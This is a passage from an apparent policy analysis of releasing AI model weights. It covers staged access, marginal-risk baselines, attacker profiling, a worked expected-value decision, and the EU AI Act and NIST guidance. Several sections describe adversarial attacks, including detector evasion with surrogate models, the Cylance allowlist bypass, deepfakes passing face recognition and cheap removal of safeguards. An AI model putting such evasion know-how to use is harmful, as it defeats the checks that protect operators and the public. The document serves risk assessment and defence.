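| October | Anthropic's three tiers | At least 129,000 flaws found by partners, and the test of safeguards |
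| November | GPT-6 Cyber for some Daybreak Red customers | Better results at finding flaws and staying within limits |

Most of this evidence concerns benefits. Finding these flaws is a real gain for defenders, though the counts are rough. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's figure of 129,000 comes from a survey of some partners and that the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But a model that finds many flaws would also be useful to an attacker, so the count alone cannot justify admitting more people. The tests of safeguards and of staying within limits bear more directly on the danger. The closest equivalent to OpenAI's flagging rate for DALL-E 2 would be the share of approved accounts a company suspended for misuse, together with an estimate of how much misuse its monitoring misses.

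The companies also choose the early users and the evidence for widening access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and the board could include people whom a company would overlook. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by reviewing organisations' applications for Specialized Access jointly with the US government, but Anthropic still decides when the evidence is good enough to widen access.

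## Deciding on a release

A developer can settle much of a release decision by working in order through the seven questions in the table. A clear answer to an early question can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if nobody has a motive to fool a classifier, there is little need to measure how much the weights would help an attacker.

| Question | Useful evidence | Answer that favours publication |
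|---|---|---|
| Who would attack? | Past incidents and what an attacker could gain | Hardly anyone |
| What can they already do? | Attacks that use only public models and tools | Nearly everything the weights would allow |
| What does publication add? | The same attacks, repeated with the weights | Very little |
| Who suffers the harm? | Who relies on the model, and whom people could use it against | Mainly people who accept the risk |
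| Can the developer replace the model? | Time to retrain it and reach every user | Yes, with a version that resists the old attacks |
| What do outsiders gain? | Tests, products and research that people want to do | A great deal |
| Would a narrower release serve them? | Which of those uses need a copy of the weights | No |

### Who would attack

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most businesses have little immediate need for robust models. Attackers often have easier methods. Someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can alter the patient's record instead of calculating changes to the scan, and malware writers can disguise a program with ready-made software.

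Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is the better choice when

z < A × p.

With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust model can afford to lose only 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy has to be at least 94.05%. Robust image classifiers usually lose far more. But a successful attack may cost more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs k times as much, the same reasoning gives

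z < kpA / (1 − p + kp),

which is 8.7 points for k = 10. This is close to the 8.5 points that robust ImageNet models lose on average compared with ordinary models of the same design. A company in this position would roughly break even, before paying for robust training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

These estimates are for models that stay private. Raff and colleagues call white-box evasion impractical against an average company because the attacker would need so much inside information. Publishing the weights supplies most of that information. They cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

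One of Raff and colleagues' eight case studies concerns Cylance, an antivirus company whose product contained a list used to recognise harmless files. Outsiders could extract the list and add strings from it to malware, which the detector then accepted. Raff and colleagues consider robust methods one of the few workable defences here, because anyone could obtain the product. Their argument therefore supports publishing a model that nobody wants to fool, but not one that is safe only because attackers don't have it. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and successful suppliers of models that other companies build into products. The last group would include the publisher of a popular image backbone.

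Raff and colleagues chose their values for p by judgement, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. They recommend that operators check a random sample of predictions by hand. If 300 checked predictions include no attack, attacks probably make up less than 1% of the total, because a rate of 1% would produce no attacks in a sample that size only about 5% of the time. But the check covers only past inputs, and publication may attract new attackers.

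### What publication adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what attackers can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

The second term is the baseline, and the main difficulty is choosing it. TechFreedom (2024), an American advocacy group, quotes a definition from the NTIA, a US government agency. The definition compares open weights with closed models or with "other technologies more generally". These comparisons can give very different answers.

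In a hypothetical example, 2 attackers in 100 would succeed using a search engine, 3 using a hosted model that blocks most of their requests, 5 using the open-weight models already available, and 8 using the new model. Publishing the new model then adds 6, 5 or 3 successes per 100 attackers, depending on which of the other tools is the baseline. A developer who wants to publish has an incentive to choose existing open-weight models as the baseline, because that gives the smallest increase.

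For a detector, the baseline depends on the surrogates that forgers already have. In the deepfake tests, the average attack success rate was 39 percentage points higher with the target's own weights than with another detector's. Publication may raise the rate by much more if no similar detector is already public.

The baseline also rises with every release, so a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous one, as Wallace and colleagues warned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers periodically review this accumulated risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM language models.

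A sensible baseline is what the same attackers could do on the day of the decision if the developer kept the model private. It includes everything already public. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, it excludes models that others might publish later. A second baseline, fixed at an earlier date, would show how much risk a series of releases has added.

Two developers can use the same existing tools and still get results that can't be compared, because they assume different attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to over six months.

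This scale has five levels for money. The roughly $100 attack in *Deep Ignorance* is at the lowest level, and the $1 million attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss is at the fourth.

Few developers describe potential attackers this precisely. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 companies for descriptions of who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One company, Magic, specified a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and at least three described no attacker at all. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek mostly haven't published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

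The taxonomy does not cover people who evade detectors, but most of its attributes would fit them. The student who invented Andrew Walz would rank at or near the bottom on most of them. Profiling one attacker can mislead, because skilled attackers can share altered models with ordinary users, as Tse and colleagues note. The developer should therefore test against the most capable attacker who is likely to share the result, even if most attackers are amateurs.

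### Harm, replacement and narrower access

Developers do not always bear the harm from their releases. A company that publishes its spam filter will lose customers if spammers learn to evade it. The publisher of an image generator may lose nothing when someone uses it to make abusive pictures of a stranger, so a developer that counts only its own losses will publish too readily.

An operator can sometimes replace a vulnerable model with a method that doesn't use one. Raff and colleagues describe how criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. The researchers suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. A developer should ask whether its users have such a fallback before assuming that they must depend on a fragile classifier.

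To find out whether a narrower release would be enough, the developer can list what each group of outsiders wants to do and the least access that would allow it. Fact-checkers only need to query the model. Researchers who measure robustness need the weights, but not necessarily on their own computers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest sandboxes, which are controlled systems where researchers can work with a model without downloading the weights. They also suggest downloads for approved researchers, following the example of UK Biobank and dbGaP, two archives of sensitive biomedical data.

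Some people do not need the best model. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a small or distilled model would meet most needs in teaching. Releasing only a smaller model suits language models, whose danger grows with their ability, better than detectors, because attackers can use a cut-down detector as a surrogate for the full one.

### A worked decision

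The numbers in this example are invented. Publishing a model is worth 10 a year to everyone who benefits, and gated access is worth 7. If the model proves exploitable, the yearly loss is 60 if it is published and 12 if access is gated. These losses exclude harm that attackers could do anyway.

| Yearly result | Model is safe | Model is exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 10 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
| Gate | 7 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
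| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

If q is the chance that the model is exploitable, the expected results for a single year are

publish: 10 − 60q

gate: 7 − 12q.

Publishing is better when 48q is less than 3, which means q is below 6.25%. At q = 5%, publishing gives 7 and gating gives 6.4, so publishing is the better choice for a developer who looks only one year ahead.

The developer can also gate the model for the first year, then publish it for the second if it proves safe and withdraw it if not. We assume for now that the developer learns for certain during the first year whether the model is safe. The second year then has a 95% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 9.5 on average.

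| Plan at q = 5% | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Gate for both years | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Gate, learn the truth, then publish or withdraw | 6.4 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| Gate, learn nothing, then publish | 6.4 | 7 | 13.4 |

Waiting is now the best plan because nobody can undo publication, although publishing is the better choice in any single year. If the developer could recall every copy after a bad first year, publishing at once would have an expected value of 7 + 9.5 = 16.5, which is higher than that of waiting. Without a recall, the developer has a 5% chance of losing another 50 in the second year, which lowers the expected value of publishing by 2.5, to 14.

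The longer people will use the model, the stronger the case for waiting. Over two years, publishing immediately is better only if q is below about 3.1%, and over five years only if it is below about 1.2%. These figures assume a constant yearly loss, which would fall if the model became obsolete or better ones became public.

A gated year that reveals nothing only delays the benefits, and the total falls to 13.4. Real trials are usually somewhere in between. Suppose that the trial exposes an exploitable model with probability s and never condemns a safe one. Waiting then gives

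13.4 + 2.5s,

which exceeds 14 when s is more than 24%. So even a fairly weak trial can justify waiting in this example. False alarms also have a cost. If the trial always exposes an exploitable model but wrongly condemns one safe model in five, the advantage of waiting disappears.

A year without an incident does not show that s is high, because vetted users may never try what an attacker would. According to Zhang, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The trial becomes more informative if, during the gated year, the developer pays people to attack the model, gives them the weights and allows them to publish what they find.

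The baseline can matter more than any of this. If attackers could cause five-sixths of the harm with models already available, the marginal losses fall from 60 and 12 to 10 and 2, and publishing is better in a single year for any q below 37.5% rather than 6.25%. Two developers with identical test results could reach opposite decisions because they disagree about which models count as already available.

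### Published frameworks

No published framework turns the decision into a calculation like this one. Three recent proposals differ on what should determine access and who should decide.

| Proposal | What determines access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | An overall judgement of the setting, the attackers, the model's abilities and society's defences | The developer |
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety | The developer, under standards that public institutes help to write |
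| Toh and Jain | The strictest result on any of four scales: capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record | Preferably an independent body |

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has modified the model for harm, and the developer publishes the weights. The developer restricts or stages the release in the yellow zone and suspends it in the red zone. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested first. The developer then widened access through a hosted service and released the weights last.

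The yellow zone corresponds to the gated year in the worked example. The framework also treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer cannot monitor or block the open-weight model's users. This is sound, but the framework gives no figure for how much lower. Developers have to weigh the four factors together, so those with an interest in publishing, such as Z.AI, have a lot of discretion.

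Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models well below that level need only light checks. As closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities could need less testing each year. Closed models are also a lenient baseline, since their providers can refuse requests and close accounts. Adding a fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid both problems.

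Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should have to show credible evidence that it can manage the risks before opening a model. In the worked example, a developer whose only evidence is an estimate of 5% could not publish at once, even for a single year. This precaution is reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic. It would be excessive for a breast-screening model that few people want to fool, but the proposal covers only advanced general-purpose models. The proposal also depends on better safeguards. It describes TAR as promising, but later tests by Hossain and colleagues do not support this.

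In Toh and Jain's scheme, a model that scores low on three scales and high on the fourth goes in the strictest tier, where nobody can download the weights. This rule is harder to manipulate than an overall judgement, but it ignores what attackers can already do, so a model could be withheld even though an equally capable one was already public. The independent body they prefer would at least remove the developer's conflict of interest.

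All three proposals are about general-purpose models that people might misuse, so they need adapting for detectors. A detector's developer would ask about its accuracy under attack instead of dangerous abilities, and about how quickly the operator can install a replacement.

### Official guidance

American guidance on general-purpose models is voluntary. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not immediately restrict the weights, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft set of practices for identifying, measuring and reducing misuse. TechFreedom complained that the first draft failed to apply the NTIA's marginal analysis to open models. After comments from more than 70 experts, NIST revised the draft and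 added an appendix on ways to test models.

On evasion, NIST warns that developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, without the kind of proof that supports modern cryptography.

The most direct advice against publication comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its entries, as reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, advise organisations to limit what they reveal about the AI in their products, including researchers' names and other details from which an attacker could infer the design. They also recommend limiting the release of model files and keeping models off users' devices. According to PromptRiskDB, public files can help attackers build a surrogate model, or attack the product directly if the files include part of the working model.

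MITRE's advice is about protecting an organisation's own systems, so it leaves out what outsiders would gain from publication. It does suggest a useful check on how much of the working product a release would contain. If a company publishes a research model and runs a different one in its product, the two should differ in design as well as training, so that the public model is a poorer surrogate for attacking the product.

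### EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for robustness but has no rule on whether developers should publish weights. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 15 will require those systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It sets no minimum accuracy under attack. The provider of the finished system must comply, so a company that builds a high-risk product on a public backbone has to deal with the weaknesses it inherits.

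The Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Toh and Jain note that the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

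A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. A model that only approved researchers can download would probably not qualify for the open-source exemption, because its weights are not public. A developer who chooses gated access for safety may therefore have more paperwork than one who publishes the weights.
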